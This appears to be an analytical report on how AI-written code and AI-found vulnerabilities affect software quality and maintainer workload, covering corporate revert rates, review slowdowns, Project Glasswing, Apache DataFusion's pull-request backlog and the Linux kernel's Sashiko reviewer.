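The share of the company's pull requests that were reverts, which undo merged changes, fell slightly as AI use grew. Reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times the earlier level, while all pull requests per developer rose to 1.8 times. If thinner review had let many more regressions through, the share of reverts should have risen.

For each pull request merged after the mandate, he and colleagues also checked whether its author opened a bug fix in the same repository within 7 or 14 days. Authors did so about five percentage points more often within a week of merging an AI-labelled change than after other changes. But they also opened new features about five points more often, which suggests that they were busier. The difference between the two effects was 0.3 points at 7 days and 0.6 points at 14, and either could easily be chance.

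He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they say they can't rule out some harm to quality. That interpretation seems right.

The number of reverts can grow even when their share of merged changes is stable. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes one month and reverts 20, then later merges 3,100 a month and reverts 50. The share falls from 2% to 1.6%, but users now run into two and a half times as many changes bad enough to undo. Reverts also come after merges, so while volume is climbing, dividing the reverts of last month's smaller output by this month's larger output makes the share look too low.

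After the mandate, AI-labelled pull requests were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts than other pull requests. This isn't strong evidence that AI-written changes are reverted less often, because the figure counts pull requests that undo earlier changes, not those that were later undone. Developers can revert a change on GitHub with a couple of clicks and without an agent, so the figure mostly reflects who writes reverts.

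The test for follow-up fixes is too coarse to detect a moderate effect. After 45.5% of merged pull requests, the author opened a bug fix in the same repository within a week, and most of those fixes may have been unrelated to the earlier change. *Who Finishes the Job?* found a gap of only 1.3 percentage points in verified fixes between agents' and people's merges. The margin of error in He and colleagues' test works out to about two points in either direction, so it could easily have missed a gap that size. The test also misses any fix made by the author's colleagues.

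Two weeks is also short, given that the median regression in Li and Paxson's sample took 33 days to repair. The company's volume was highest in the last months of the data, so the code that got the least human attention also had the least time to fail. The data don't cover outages or other incidents, and they can't show whether the code has become harder to maintain.

The labels could mislead too, because developers may have given AI the safer jobs.

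Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew by a factor of 2.6, compared with 2.1 for features and 1.8 for pull requests overall. By these estimates, fixes rose from about 14% of a developer's pull requests to about 20%. Developers may have been clearing a backlog of old bugs that AI had made easier to fix, or they may have been repairing new bugs in AI-written code. He and colleagues couldn't tell which, because they had no access to the company's bug tracker. Some of the increase may also come from how they sorted pull requests, since they relied mainly on titles and AI tools write more uniform titles than people do.

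Most of the growth happened where regressions were probably least likely. Adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% could be due to chance. Older code tends to have more callers and more undocumented behaviour, so a company that got the same increase in its oldest systems might not see its revert rate stay as steady.

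LeadDev, a trade publication for engineering managers, describes a University of Chicago study with a similar result. Companies that made Cursor's agent their default merged 39% more pull requests with no significant rise in reverts, though this study also covers only the short run.

### Elsewhere, review slowed down

Most companies have not tripled their output, and their reviewers seem to have coped differently. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from an engineering analytics platform to compare firms that adopted AI tools at different times. The August version covers 718 firms. After a firm adopted agents, its pull requests rose by 23%, but the number of tasks it finished and deployed did not rise significantly, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%.

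Chen and Stratton attribute this gap to code review. Cross (2026), in *SonarQube Cuts PR Review Load Slowed by AI Agents*, reports that the time from opening a pull request to merging it rose by 49%, and that the share in which a reviewer formally requested changes nearly doubled from 13%. For every 100 pull requests such a firm used to handle, of which reviewers sent back 13, it handled 123 with agents, and reviewers sent back about 30.

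A November revision uses data up to August 2026 and finds larger effects. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports its results for 655 firms. Pull requests rose by 35.7%, time to approval by 56.1% and comments per change by 38.6%. Finished tasks rose by 13.7%, a result of borderline statistical significance. The firms shifted people's time from coding to review, with about 23% less work on coding and 43% more on review. Bug reports per developer didn't change significantly.

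Two days earlier, Woodruff, a software developer, had published an essay arguing that most teams respond to large volumes of AI code by approving it without much thought. After reading the revised paper, Woodruff withdrew the claim and now argues that the slowdown is a safeguard, because more code arrives in worse condition and reviewers send the bad parts back. The rise in requested changes supports this. But Woodruff notes that firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most. The number of bug reports also doesn't measure outages, though one engineer whom Chen and Stratton interviewed described outages caused by AI-generated commits, after which the company required senior approval for AI code.

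The difference in volume may explain why He and colleagues' company behaved differently. A firm with a third more pull requests can move some people from writing to reviewing, but a firm with three times as many would need most of its engineers to review, and they would have to know the code. In Chen and Stratton's data, the reviewer was already familiar with the code in 82.8% of reviews, compared with 17.2% if firms had assigned reviewers at random. New hires therefore don't add much review capacity until they have learned the system.

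### Much more code, a little more software

The counts of AI-written code also overstate how much new code reaches users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured output at successive stages, from writing lines to releasing a finished product. According to MIT Sloan, the study used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. LeadDev reports that agents raised lines written by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by only 20%.

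Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to the human work that remains between writing and release, including review. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and higher values mean that more of one can make up for less of the other.

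An elasticity of substitution of 0.25 means that AI and human effort are almost as hard to substitute for each other as left and right shoes. If the two start out equally important in economists' usual formula, doubling AI effort while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. No increase in AI effort alone can raise output by more than 26%.

As long as reviewers hold changes back, regressions that reach users should grow much more slowly than the amount of code. But slow review also limits the firm's output. Chen and Stratton simulated the years to 2031 and, according to Woodruff, found that software output would rise by 57.8% if review continued at its present pace and by 341.4% if it sped up as much as coding. Woodruff expects managers to come under pressure to cut review to get the larger increase. They could speed it up with smaller changes and better tests, or they could let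 more changes through unread. Either would shorten the time to approval.

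## Open-source maintainers under load: Project Glasswing and Apache DataFusion

Unlike firms, open-source projects usually can't move staff to code review. Their maintainers are often volunteers, and anyone can send them work. In 2026, they had many more AI-reported flaws to fix and AI-generated patches to review.

Most of the evidence on the reports comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026 to find vulnerabilities in important software before attackers did. The project used Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had withheld from the public because attackers could use it to do harm. About 50 partner organizations searched their own code with the model, while Anthropic searched more than 1,000 open-source projects.

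### From 23,019 suspected flaws to 75 patches

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May 22 the model had found 23,019 suspected flaws in open-source code and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 by trying to reproduce them. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real but rated only 1,094 (62.4%) high or critical.

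Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14%. Another 827 serious flaws were confirmed but not yet reported. Some of the 530 had not passed the outside check, because some maintainers had asked for reports straight from the model. Anthropic had sent 1,129 reports that way, and the model rated 175 of those flaws as serious.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Many reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get before a flaw becomes public. Some projects patch flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic was probably missing some patches. Maintainers were also overloaded; several said they were badly short of time, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly so that they could design patches. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably leaves out flaws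 nobody had patched yet.

Anthropic also publishes a dashboard with totals for flaws of every severity. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the May totals in a security mailing list post, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November totals.

| Flaws of every severity | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suspected | 23,019 | 37,966 |
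| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, reports increased by about 21 a day and known patches by about three. The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number of flaws without one tripled.

By late August, the 90 days had passed for every flaw reported by May 22. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws among those first 1,596, maintainers would have patched only 39% of them. The true share could be somewhat higher, because some of the 1,596 may have been duplicates and Anthropic still misses some patches. But the main reason so many remain open can't be that they were reported recently. Either the maintainers lack time or they don't think the flaws are urgent.

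### Why an outside count found only 217 fixes

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much more critical. VulnCheck counted 217 fixes for the 37,966 suspected flaws, only 15 more than in September.

KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), published on a German site, compares the two counts. VulnCheck counted the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings. The dashboard's 629 includes every reported flaw that maintainers have since patched, whether or not they replied to the report. *Glasswing* also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and advertises its own products at the end of its article.

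The trend differs greatly between the two counts. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gave the dashboard's total as 421 patches. By November, that total had risen by 208, while the ledger's total had risen by 15.

VulnCheck also misreads the ledger's duplicates, which rose from two to more than 1,600 in the same period, as flaws that other people found first while Anthropic's reports were waiting. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. Waiting does cause problems, but on a smaller scale. Garrity found 18 flaws that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them.

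VulnCheck's own search found 442 CVE numbers credited to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026. Attackers are known to have exploited two of the 442. Many of the others may not be urgent. Garrity found that, among flaws in the ledger rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

### What curl's maintainers found in 45 reports

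Outside checking takes so long that Anthropic now lets projects skip it. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes a service that sends projects reports as soon as the model writes them. The service is meant for projects that already keep up with their serious reports.

The project behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, joined at the end of October. On November 5 it received 45 vulnerability reports in one email. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers agreed five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs, and one was completely wrong.

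Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, but only five (11%) identified what curl considers a vulnerability. The outside firms' success rate, which had reached 94.2% by November, isn't directly comparable because it covers only the 17% of suspected flaws they have checked, and it includes duplicates and flaws the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Curl has also raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability.

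Many of the reports included a proposed patch. Some patches were almost exactly what the code needed, but more often a maintainer had to work through a long report and write the fix. The completely wrong report recommended replacing correct code with code that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. A hurried maintainer who trusted it would have merged a regression labeled as a security fix. We can't calculate a failure rate from this case because Stenberg doesn't say how many of the reports included a patch.

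On November 18, eleven of the 41 reported bugs were still open, so curl had dealt with about 30 in two weeks. That's a much higher share than in Project Glasswing as a whole. But curl had volunteered for the scan, and its maintainers worked hard to get through the reports.

### Faster patching at companies and at Mozilla

Companies that own the code they scan have patched flaws much faster. Anthropic sells them Claude Security, a tool that scans code and writes instructions for a patch. According to Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta*, a customer can open those instructions in Claude Code to work through the fix. In Claude Security's first three weeks, customers used the model Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, or about 100 a day.

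Anthropic attributes the difference largely to who does the work. A company's engineers can change their own code immediately, whereas someone who finds a flaw in an open-source project usually has to report it privately to a volunteer. But Anthropic doesn't say how many companies made the 2,100 fixes or how serious the flaws were, so the total could come from many companies each fixing a few minor flaws.

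Firefox is open source too, but its maker, Mozilla, has paid staff. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Mozilla's statement that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with Mythos Preview. Firefox 148 had fixed 22 found with an earlier Claude model. Open-source projects can therefore patch code quickly if they have enough people.

Later releases have also had many fixes. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) counts 167 vulnerabilities fixed in the October release, including some that people found without AI. That number isn't directly comparable with the totals for older releases. According to Braun and Kerschbaumer's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (2026), Mozilla used to group memory bugs it found itself under one CVE number and now publishes a separate advisory for each.

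### No figure for regressions

Neither Anthropic's May report nor its dashboard gives the number of these fixes that caused regressions, whether in open-source projects, customers' code or Firefox. The dashboard counts a flaw as patched once a patch lands after the flaw is reported, even if the patch fixes only part of the flaw or breaks something else.

Rates from older studies suggest how large the problem could be. If the 629 open-source patches failed as often as the human security patches Li and Paxson studied, about 30 caused a regression and about 47 were incomplete. In the earlier count, 12.2% of all changes to Firefox introduced a bug. At that rate, the 271 Firefox fixes would have introduced about 33 new bugs, assuming one change per vulnerability.

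The real numbers could be lower, since many reports include a reproducer (a small program or file that triggers the flaw), which developers can use to test the patch. They could also be higher if maintainers are rushing. Anthropic doesn't say whether people or AI wrote the open-source patches, so a measured failure rate for them couldn't be treated as a failure rate for AI patches.

Anthropic also advises software makers to release fixes faster and network defenders to spend less time testing patches before installing them. This gives attackers less time to use a known flaw, but fewer regressions will be noticed before a patch is in wide use. Which risk is greater depends on the flaw. If it lets strangers run code on a server, a quick patch is usually the better choice, even with some risk of a regression. There's little reason to hurry with the low-severity bugs reported to curl.

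### DataFusion's 500 open pull requests

Project Glasswing mostly sent maintainers descriptions of flaws. Apache DataFusion, an open-source program that runs database queries, had too many finished patches. Its maintainer Lamb (2026) reports in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* that the project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer and 500 by mid-October. The monthly number of people opening their first pull request more than tripled between June and October.

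One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours. Several accounts sent pull requests to more than 20 repositories within 30 days, and some had submitted more than 500 in total. Lamb thinks most of the new pull requests came from short prompts to AI agents, with little or no human review before submission. That is an inference from how fast they arrived, but it's hard to see how a person could have checked 12 changes to a database engine in under three hours.

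Lamb doesn't accuse these contributors of bad intentions. Someone who tells an agent to find and fix bugs in open-source projects may well think they're doing the maintainers a favor. But a maintainer needs much longer to review each pull request than the minute a contributor spends creating it.

Many of the patches ran correctly but weren't useful. They solved the wrong problem, solved a problem nobody had, or treated a symptom instead of the cause. Lamb adds that all of these faults are common in pull requests written entirely by people.

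The clearest example of regressions involved subqueries, which are queries inside other queries. A shop might ask for every customer who spent more than the average for their own city. To answer this, the database has to work out each city's average, and there are many ways to do that incorrectly. Several contributors sent patches that each added a special case for one new kind of query, and each patch introduced multiple bugs that made DataFusion return wrong results.

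In a database, wrong results are worse than a crash because users may not notice them for months. The contributors' patches treated symptoms, as did many of the failed kernel fixes described earlier. DataFusion's maintainers stopped accepting the patches and began working on a general design for subqueries. A reviewer looking at one patch at a time could easily have approved each of them, since the problem was clearer from the whole series.

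### Matching the reviewer's effort to the author's

Lamb used to believe that every contributor deserved a careful review. Writing a pull request for DataFusion meant learning the program, the programming language Rust and the project's procedures, so anyone who managed it had shown some commitment. Now that an agent can produce a pull request from a one-sentence instruction, maintainers can no longer infer much about the contributor from it.

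DataFusion therefore tries to match the effort that reviewers spend on a pull request to the effort that its author has put in. The project made four changes to its process:

- Contributors without write access (permission to change the main code) can have only three pull requests open at a time, not counting drafts. They have to decide which of their changes matter most.
- The project tells agents not to open pull requests without meaningful human oversight, and maintainers quickly close those that lack it.
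- A script labels unusually prolific authors. Maintainers close pull requests much sooner if the author doesn't answer review comments or just pastes in an agent's reply.
- Automated tests of a contributor's code now run on that contributor's GitHub allowance. In the fall, DataFusion's tests had sometimes waited more than seven hours to start on shared machines. The wait is now a few minutes.

Lamb has also started reading pull requests that another maintainer has approved, and asking for changes much more often. Some maintainers seem to approve a change just because a coding agent did, which Lamb says has hurt code quality.

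The extra questions have produced smaller patches. One pull request began with more than 1,200 changed lines, including tests, but the version DataFusion merged had 191 and showed clearly what would behave differently. Another shrank from 1,526 added lines to 1,164 after Lamb repeatedly asked the author to read the long code comments and rewrite them in their own words. Shorter patches should make faults easier to spot, though they can still be wrong.

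Despite these measures, the number of open pull requests is still rising, and Lamb doesn't expect it to stop. An unmerged pull request can't break anything for users, but it can contain a fix they need.

### Stricter rules in Linux and curl

The Linux kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman, who posts as gregkh (2026), went further in August 2026. He announced that he would no longer accept patches for staging drivers that AI wrote or helped to write. A driver is the code that lets the kernel operate a particular device, and staging drivers are those that don't yet meet the kernel's standards. The only exception is for security fixes whose authors can prove they work by testing them on the device itself.

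Someone who replied to the announcement quoted Kroah-Hartman's full post, in which he says AI tools are very good at finding suspected security problems in the kernel but estimates that at least a third of their results are wrong or harmful. The estimate covers the tools' unchecked output, not merged patches.

The staging rule checks the patch itself, whereas DataFusion's limits mostly check how the author behaves. An agent can write a polite reply to a reviewer, but it can't easily get a ten-year-old network card to test on. The test also takes very little work from the maintainer. Like the new test that GitHub's guide calls for, it is much better at catching fixes that don't work than at catching regressions.

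The rule depends partly on honesty. Kroah-Hartman says it is very obvious when a beginner has used AI. That may be so, but it is less likely to be obvious when an experienced developer edits what the agent writes.

The curl project limits how people may report flaws instead of who may write patches. It now accepts private reports only for flaws of high or critical severity, and everything else goes on its public GitHub page. The change was a response to what Stenberg calls an avalanche of reports. He says that over 90% of submissions in recent years were quickly found to be below high severity. Publishing the less severe flaws lets anyone help assess and fix them, but it also exposes them to attackers before a fix exists.

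### What the limits cost

None of these projects has published how many good fixes it refused or delayed. In the broader laboratory tests described earlier, the best agents fixed about 60% to 70% of bugs correctly. If the pull requests that DataFusion closes unread are equally good, more than half of them contain a correct patch.

Most of those patches would never have been merged anyway, because nobody had time to read them. Suppose a project receives 200 pull requests a month, and its maintainers can review 100 and merge only the good ones. Half of the 200 come from people who put in little effort, and 40 of these are good, compared with 80 of the half from people who put in more. If the maintainers pick 100 at random, they will merge about 60 good patches. If they refuse the first group and review all of the second, they will turn away 40 good patches but merge 80, so users get 20 more.

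The example works only if effort is a good guide to quality, and Lamb gives no figures on this. If both groups of patches were equally good, the limit would not change the total, and if the low-effort patches were better, it would reduce the total. As models improve, a patch from an unsupervised agent may well become as reliable as one from a careful newcomer. The case for screening by effort would then depend mainly on whether the author will stay to maintain the code.

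The cap of three open pull requests can also delay careful contributors. Suppose a contributor has 12 sound fixes and each takes two weeks to review. Without the cap, all 12 could be merged within two weeks if enough reviewers were free, but at three at a time they would take eight weeks. The contributor might also get around the cap by combining several fixes into one large pull request, which would be harder to review.

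Rejecting a security fix is a bigger loss than rejecting a convenience. If the pull request is public, rejecting it can even make users less safe, because an attacker can find the vulnerability by reading the patch. This is a good reason for the exception in the staging rule, but the exception doesn't help someone who finds a vulnerability in a driver for a rare device and can't get one to test a fix.

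Someone also has to decide which flaws are serious enough for an exception. Claude's severity ratings are so much higher than the maintainers' that a project relying on the submitter's rating would let in far too many reports. The maintainers would have to read and rate every report themselves, which is part of the work they were trying to avoid.

Outside pressure makes it hard for maintainers to refuse even a doubtful fix. In *The next circle of security hell*, Górny (2026) writes from experience with Gentoo, a Linux distribution. By the time a maintainer has decided that a reported flaw doesn't matter, it may already have a CVE number and an absurdly high severity score. Users' security scanners will then flag it until the project fixes it. Górny warns that people who rush to patch everything may be making things worse, but offers no figures.

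Having no limits also delays good fixes. DataFusion's seven-hour waits for tests affected every contributor. At curl, maintainers planned a summer break after about four months of what Stenberg (2026) calls huge pressure. They moved the next release back two weeks, to September 2, to leave time for whatever had piled up. This delayed every fix planned for that release, including those unrelated to AI.

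## The Linux kernel: bugs that human reviewers missed

The Linux kernel accepts more than 85,000 changes a year, and its reviewers are under the same pressure as DataFusion's. In *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system*, Gushchin and Brewer (2026) argue that the speed of large open-source projects has always depended on how fast people can review code, not how fast they can write it. Both work at Google, which built an AI reviewer called Sashiko for the kernel. The kernel is a good test for such a tool because its developers keep unusually clear records of the bugs that human reviewers missed.

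### Review by email and the "Fixes:" tag

A kernel developer usually submits a patch, or a series of patches, by emailing it to a public mailing list for that part of the kernel. Reviewers reply in the same thread and question particular lines. The developer sends one or more revised versions, and satisfied reviewers add a line such as "Reviewed-by" with their names. A maintainer then takes the patch into a separate copy of the code, and Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, later merges the maintainers' copies into the main kernel.

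When developers repair a bug, they often add a "Fixes:" tag to the commit message, with the hash and title of the commit that caused it. In July 2026, Andrew Morton (2026), who maintains the memory-management code, added this tag to two patches for a bug he dated to 2018:

`Fixes: 3b77e8c8cde5 ("mm/thp: make is_huge_zero_pmd() safe and quicker")`

SZZ infers a bug's origin from the lines that a fix changes. With a "Fixes:" tag, somebody who has studied the bug names the commit that introduced it, so the link can be right even if the fix only adds lines or is in a different file. But the tags aren't always precise. Morton, for example, put the same tag on both patches to simplify their dependencies.

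Every commit named in a tag was already in the kernel, so the tags record faults that reviewers missed. They don't cover faults that nobody has found yet or those that reviewers caught before merging.

### How Sashiko reads a patch

Gushchin (2026) announced the tool in March in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*. Sashiko used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and built on prompts by Chris Mason, another kernel developer. Google had already transferred ownership of the project to the Linux Foundation.

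The documentation, the Linux Foundation's *sashiko 0.2.5*, lists eleven stages. In the first seven, the model examines the patch with a different question each time:

1. Is the overall idea sound, and would it break programs that rely on the kernel?
2. Does the code do what the commit message says, with nothing missing and no undocumented side effects?
3. Does the code take the right path in every case, including when something fails?
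4. Does it release memory and other resources correctly?
5. Can simultaneous operations interfere with each other?
6. Could an attacker exploit it?
7. If it controls a device, does it handle the hardware correctly?

The other four stages turn the answers into a review. The model merges duplicate concerns, then compares them with concerns it has already investigated and dismissed. It checks the remaining ones against the code, rates their severity, and writes an email in the style of a kernel reviewer.

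Sashiko also searches code that the patch doesn't change. That matters for bugs like the one in the network-device patch described earlier, whose author misunderstood what an existing function returned.

### What the 53.6% measures

Sashiko's developers tested it on the latest 1,000 kernel commits with "Fixes:" tags, and it found 53.6% of the original bugs. They didn't filter the sample, so it includes build failures and performance problems that Gushchin considers very hard or impossible to spot by reading code. A couple of months earlier, the rate was in the low 30s.

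The detection rate has risen again since then. *Google unveils Sashiko AI review tool for Linux kernel* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Sashiko with the newer model Gemini 4 Carbon found 75.8% of nearly 1,000 historical bugs that reviewers had missed. Some of this gain could come from memorization, since kernel fixes are public and the newer model may have seen them in training.

Gushchin pointed out that human reviewers had missed 100% of the bugs in the original test, and the documentation says that Sashiko is therefore "in some sense" already above the human level. But the developers included only bugs that had reached the kernel, so by definition, reviewers had missed all of them.

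Suppose developers submit 1,000 faulty patches and reviewers stop 900. The other 100 enter the kernel, and later fixes name them in "Fixes:" tags. A sample drawn from those tags contains only bugs that reviewers missed, so their miss rate in the sample is 100%, even though they caught 90% of the faulty patches. It would still be 100% if they had stopped only 100 of the 1,000. Sashiko would likewise score 0% on a test made up only of bugs it had overlooked.

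The patches that introduced some of these bugs may never have had an independent reviewer. Morton says he delays or drops memory-management patches that lack enough review. But he agreed with another developer, Pedro Falcato, that nobody except the patches' own authors reviews changes to two parts of the code.

The test does show how much Sashiko could add to human review. At a detection rate of 53.6%, it would find about 54 of the 100 escaped faults in the first example, raising the combined catch rate from 90% to about 95%. In the second, it would find about 482 of 900, raising the rate from 10% to 58%. Escaped faults would fall by more than half in both cases if developers fixed everything it correctly flagged and people reviewed as carefully as before. A test of whether Sashiko could replace a human reviewer would also have to include the bugs that people catch.

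### The dispute over making it mandatory

Within days of the announcement, Morton said he would not accept a series of memory-management patches until its author had resolved or convincingly refuted all of Sashiko's questions. Lorenzo Stoakes (2026), who also maintains memory-management code, objected strongly. Stoakes had just worked a 13-hour day revising three series of patches. Sashiko had failed to apply two of the series to its copy of the code, although both applied to Morton's.

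Morton (2026) defended the rule by counting the replies to emails in which he had mentioned Sashiko. In 22 cases the patch's author agreed that it needed changes, and in two the author disagreed. One reply was unclear, a few said that other code needed changing, and 10 to 15 emails had no reply yet. Morton argued that not adding bugs comes first, and that even a 50% hit rate would justify the time spent checking.

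Of the 24 authors who gave a clear answer about their own patch, 92% agreed to change something. Stoakes included the unanswered emails and got 22 out of 35, or 63%. His more important objection was that a review counted as a success if even one of its comments was right. In his experience, only about half of the individual comments were valid.

A tool can have a high success rate per review and a much lower one per comment. If each comment has a 50% chance of being valid, independently of the others, the chance that a review contains something useful rises quickly with its length:

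| Comments in a review | Chance that at least one is valid |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 88% |
| 4 | 94% |

*What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), an analysis by a Microsoft employee who works on Linux, extracted 466 comments from 204 reviews of memory-management patches, or about 2.3 per review. At that average, Stoakes's 50% success rate per comment would give roughly 75% to 80% per review. This is between his 63% and the 92% from Morton's clear replies, so the two men's figures are compatible. Morton's sample may also be unusually good, since he wrote the emails himself and may have passed on the comments that looked most serious.

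Sashiko's developers give a lower estimate of false alarms, based on a limited number of manual checks. According to the documentation, the rate is "well within 20% range", and most of the false alarms are in a gray zone. False alarms are harder to measure than missed bugs because a later fix proves that a bug existed, but nothing similar proves that a patch is sound. Gushchin asked for a set of vetted, bug-free commits to test against.

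Part of the gap between 20% and 50% probably comes from people defining false alarms differently. A busy maintainer may count a comment as noise if it is true but too trivial to act on. Memory management could also be harder for the tool than other parts of the kernel.

Other comments are true but unrelated to the patch. The Microsoft employee's analysis sorted the 466 comments by searching for typical phrases, without checking whether the comments were correct. About 72% concerned the patch itself, 12% concerned how it interacted with existing code, and 9% described older bugs. Only 19% of reviews mentioned older bugs, but in those reviews they took up more than a quarter of the text on average. This can be a burden for an author who has to answer for somebody else's mistake, but it can also be useful. An exchange with Stoakes (2026) shows that in May 2026 a developer at Meta submitted fixes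 for six old bugs that Sashiko had found while reviewing his new feature.

### What false alarms cost

How much work a false-alarm rate creates depends on the number of comments. In the Microsoft employee's data, Sashiko commented on 252 of 406 series of memory-management patches, or 62%. At 2.3 comments for each series it commented on, 100 series would produce about 142 comments.

If a reviewer needs 20 minutes to establish that a comment is wrong, a 20% false-alarm rate means about 28 wrong comments and nine and a half hours spent on them. A 50% rate means 71 wrong comments and almost 24 hours, or three working days. The lower rate also leaves 114 valid comments instead of 71.

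Twenty minutes may be too low for difficult code. Stoakes said that many of Sashiko's comments were so complicated that only an expert could tell whether they mattered, which adds to the work of the busiest people. Running the tool again on the same patch can also produce new comments, so authors who must answer every comment could keep revising a patch and never finish.

False alarms can cause regressions. Stoakes worried that a newcomer might keep rewriting a sound patch to satisfy mistaken comments. Replying to *False positive identification rate* (Paf, 2026), a reader of the Linux news site LWN similarly argued that a tool that catches half the bugs doesn't improve the code if developers introduce twice as many in response to its other comments. Paf, who had never seen Sashiko firmly call something a bug and be wrong, thought this concern overblown. Nobody in the exchange had data on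 how often developers follow bad advice.

Many developers were less troubled by Sashiko's false alarms than Stoakes was. In *Everyone insane or what?*, pbonzini (2026) reported that most developers he had talked to found the rate acceptable, and that Sashiko had found six things worth changing in his own recent patches. He compared its false alarms to a human reviewer's questions. pm215 replied that answering a person's mistaken question teaches that person something, whereas a tool's false alarm benefits no one.

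Stoakes was already using the tool in his own reviews and never wanted to ban it. He proposed that the maintainers of each part of the code decide how to use it, and that they consider only comments that are rated high or critical and don't take long to check. Gushchin also thought it reasonable to make authors address the serious comments, but not all of them. This seems a better rule than Morton's, as long as the severity ratings are reliable, because it would keep most of the protection against serious regressions and spare reviewers much of the work.

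### Sixty patches from one prompt

Greg Kroah-Hartman, the developer behind the staging-driver rule, has tried having AI write fixes as well as review them. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman Says AI Tools Now Useful, Finding Real Bugs* (2026) quotes what he told The Register about the trial. He used what he called "a really stupid prompt" and got back 60 problems with a fix for each. About a third of the patches were wrong, but even those pointed to a fairly real problem. The rest were right but needed people to clean them up, write better descriptions and integrate them.

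Kroah-Hartman knows the kernel well enough to judge such patches, but this is still an anecdote. He didn't name the model or publish the patches in that account, and nobody else graded them. Even if we accept his grades, 60 patches is a small sample. A tool that gets a third wrong on average could get 14 wrong in one batch of 60 and 27 in another.

He also said that AI could already write dozens of usable patches for simple error conditions, such as checking whether an operation has failed. These are some of the easiest fixes, so the same tool would probably do worse on a design problem like DataFusion's subqueries. The one-third figure also applies to candidate patches before any review. The trial does suggest that reviewers should look at the problem a wrong patch was meant to solve before discarding the patch.

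### Fewer follow-up fixes since the spring

Sashiko now completes about 1,200 reviews a day on more than 100 mailing lists. That is about five reviews for every change the kernel accepts, presumably because authors submit several versions of a patch and maintainers reject many patches. Maintainers of more than 70 lists have chosen to receive its reviews by email. Google links the tool to more than 2,000 commits in the main kernel this year.

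Google's figures, which Mitchell reports, also suggest that fewer bugs are getting past review. In the 18 kernel releases before Sashiko, an average of 3.4% of commits needed a follow-up fix within 60 days. The rate fell to 2.8% in Linux 7.1 and 2.2% in Linux 7.2. If the kernel accepts 85,000 changes a year, the drop from 3.4% to 2.2% means about 1,000 fewer commits a year that need a fix within 60 days.

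The 35% fall is plausible for a tool that found more than half of the missed bugs in its test, since not every list uses it and developers don't act on every comment. But Google says it can't attribute the whole decline to Sashiko, and other things changed at the same time. TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) reports that vulnerabilities with CVE numbers rose from around 500 per release to more than 1,500 in Linux 7.2, mostly because of AI tools.

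All this searching should uncover recent mistakes sooner, which would raise the follow-up rate. But if many of the additional commits are small fixes that seldom need repair, they would lower the rate without any improvement in review. The 60-day limit also excludes many incomplete fixes, which took a median of half a year to repair in Li and Paxson's sample.

Google also followed 21,500 commits. Of those with a clean Sashiko review, 0.9% needed a follow-up fix within 60 days, compared with 7.6% of those merged despite a critical warning.

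The difference doesn't show how many bugs Sashiko prevents, because complicated patches probably get more warnings and need more repairs whoever reviews them. Sashiko's public warnings may also have prompted some of the repairs after the merge. Developers who accepted a warning usually changed the patch before merging, which removed many of the correct warnings from this group, so the 7.6% doesn't mean that the other 92.4% of critical warnings were false.

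### Regressions from AI-assisted patches

Sashiko's figures combine patches by people and AI. To calculate a regression rate for AI-assisted kernel patches, researchers would need to know which patches had AI assistance. For a time, the kernel required developers to mark these with an "Assisted-by" tag, but the maintainers decided to drop the requirement in October 2026, according to *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026).

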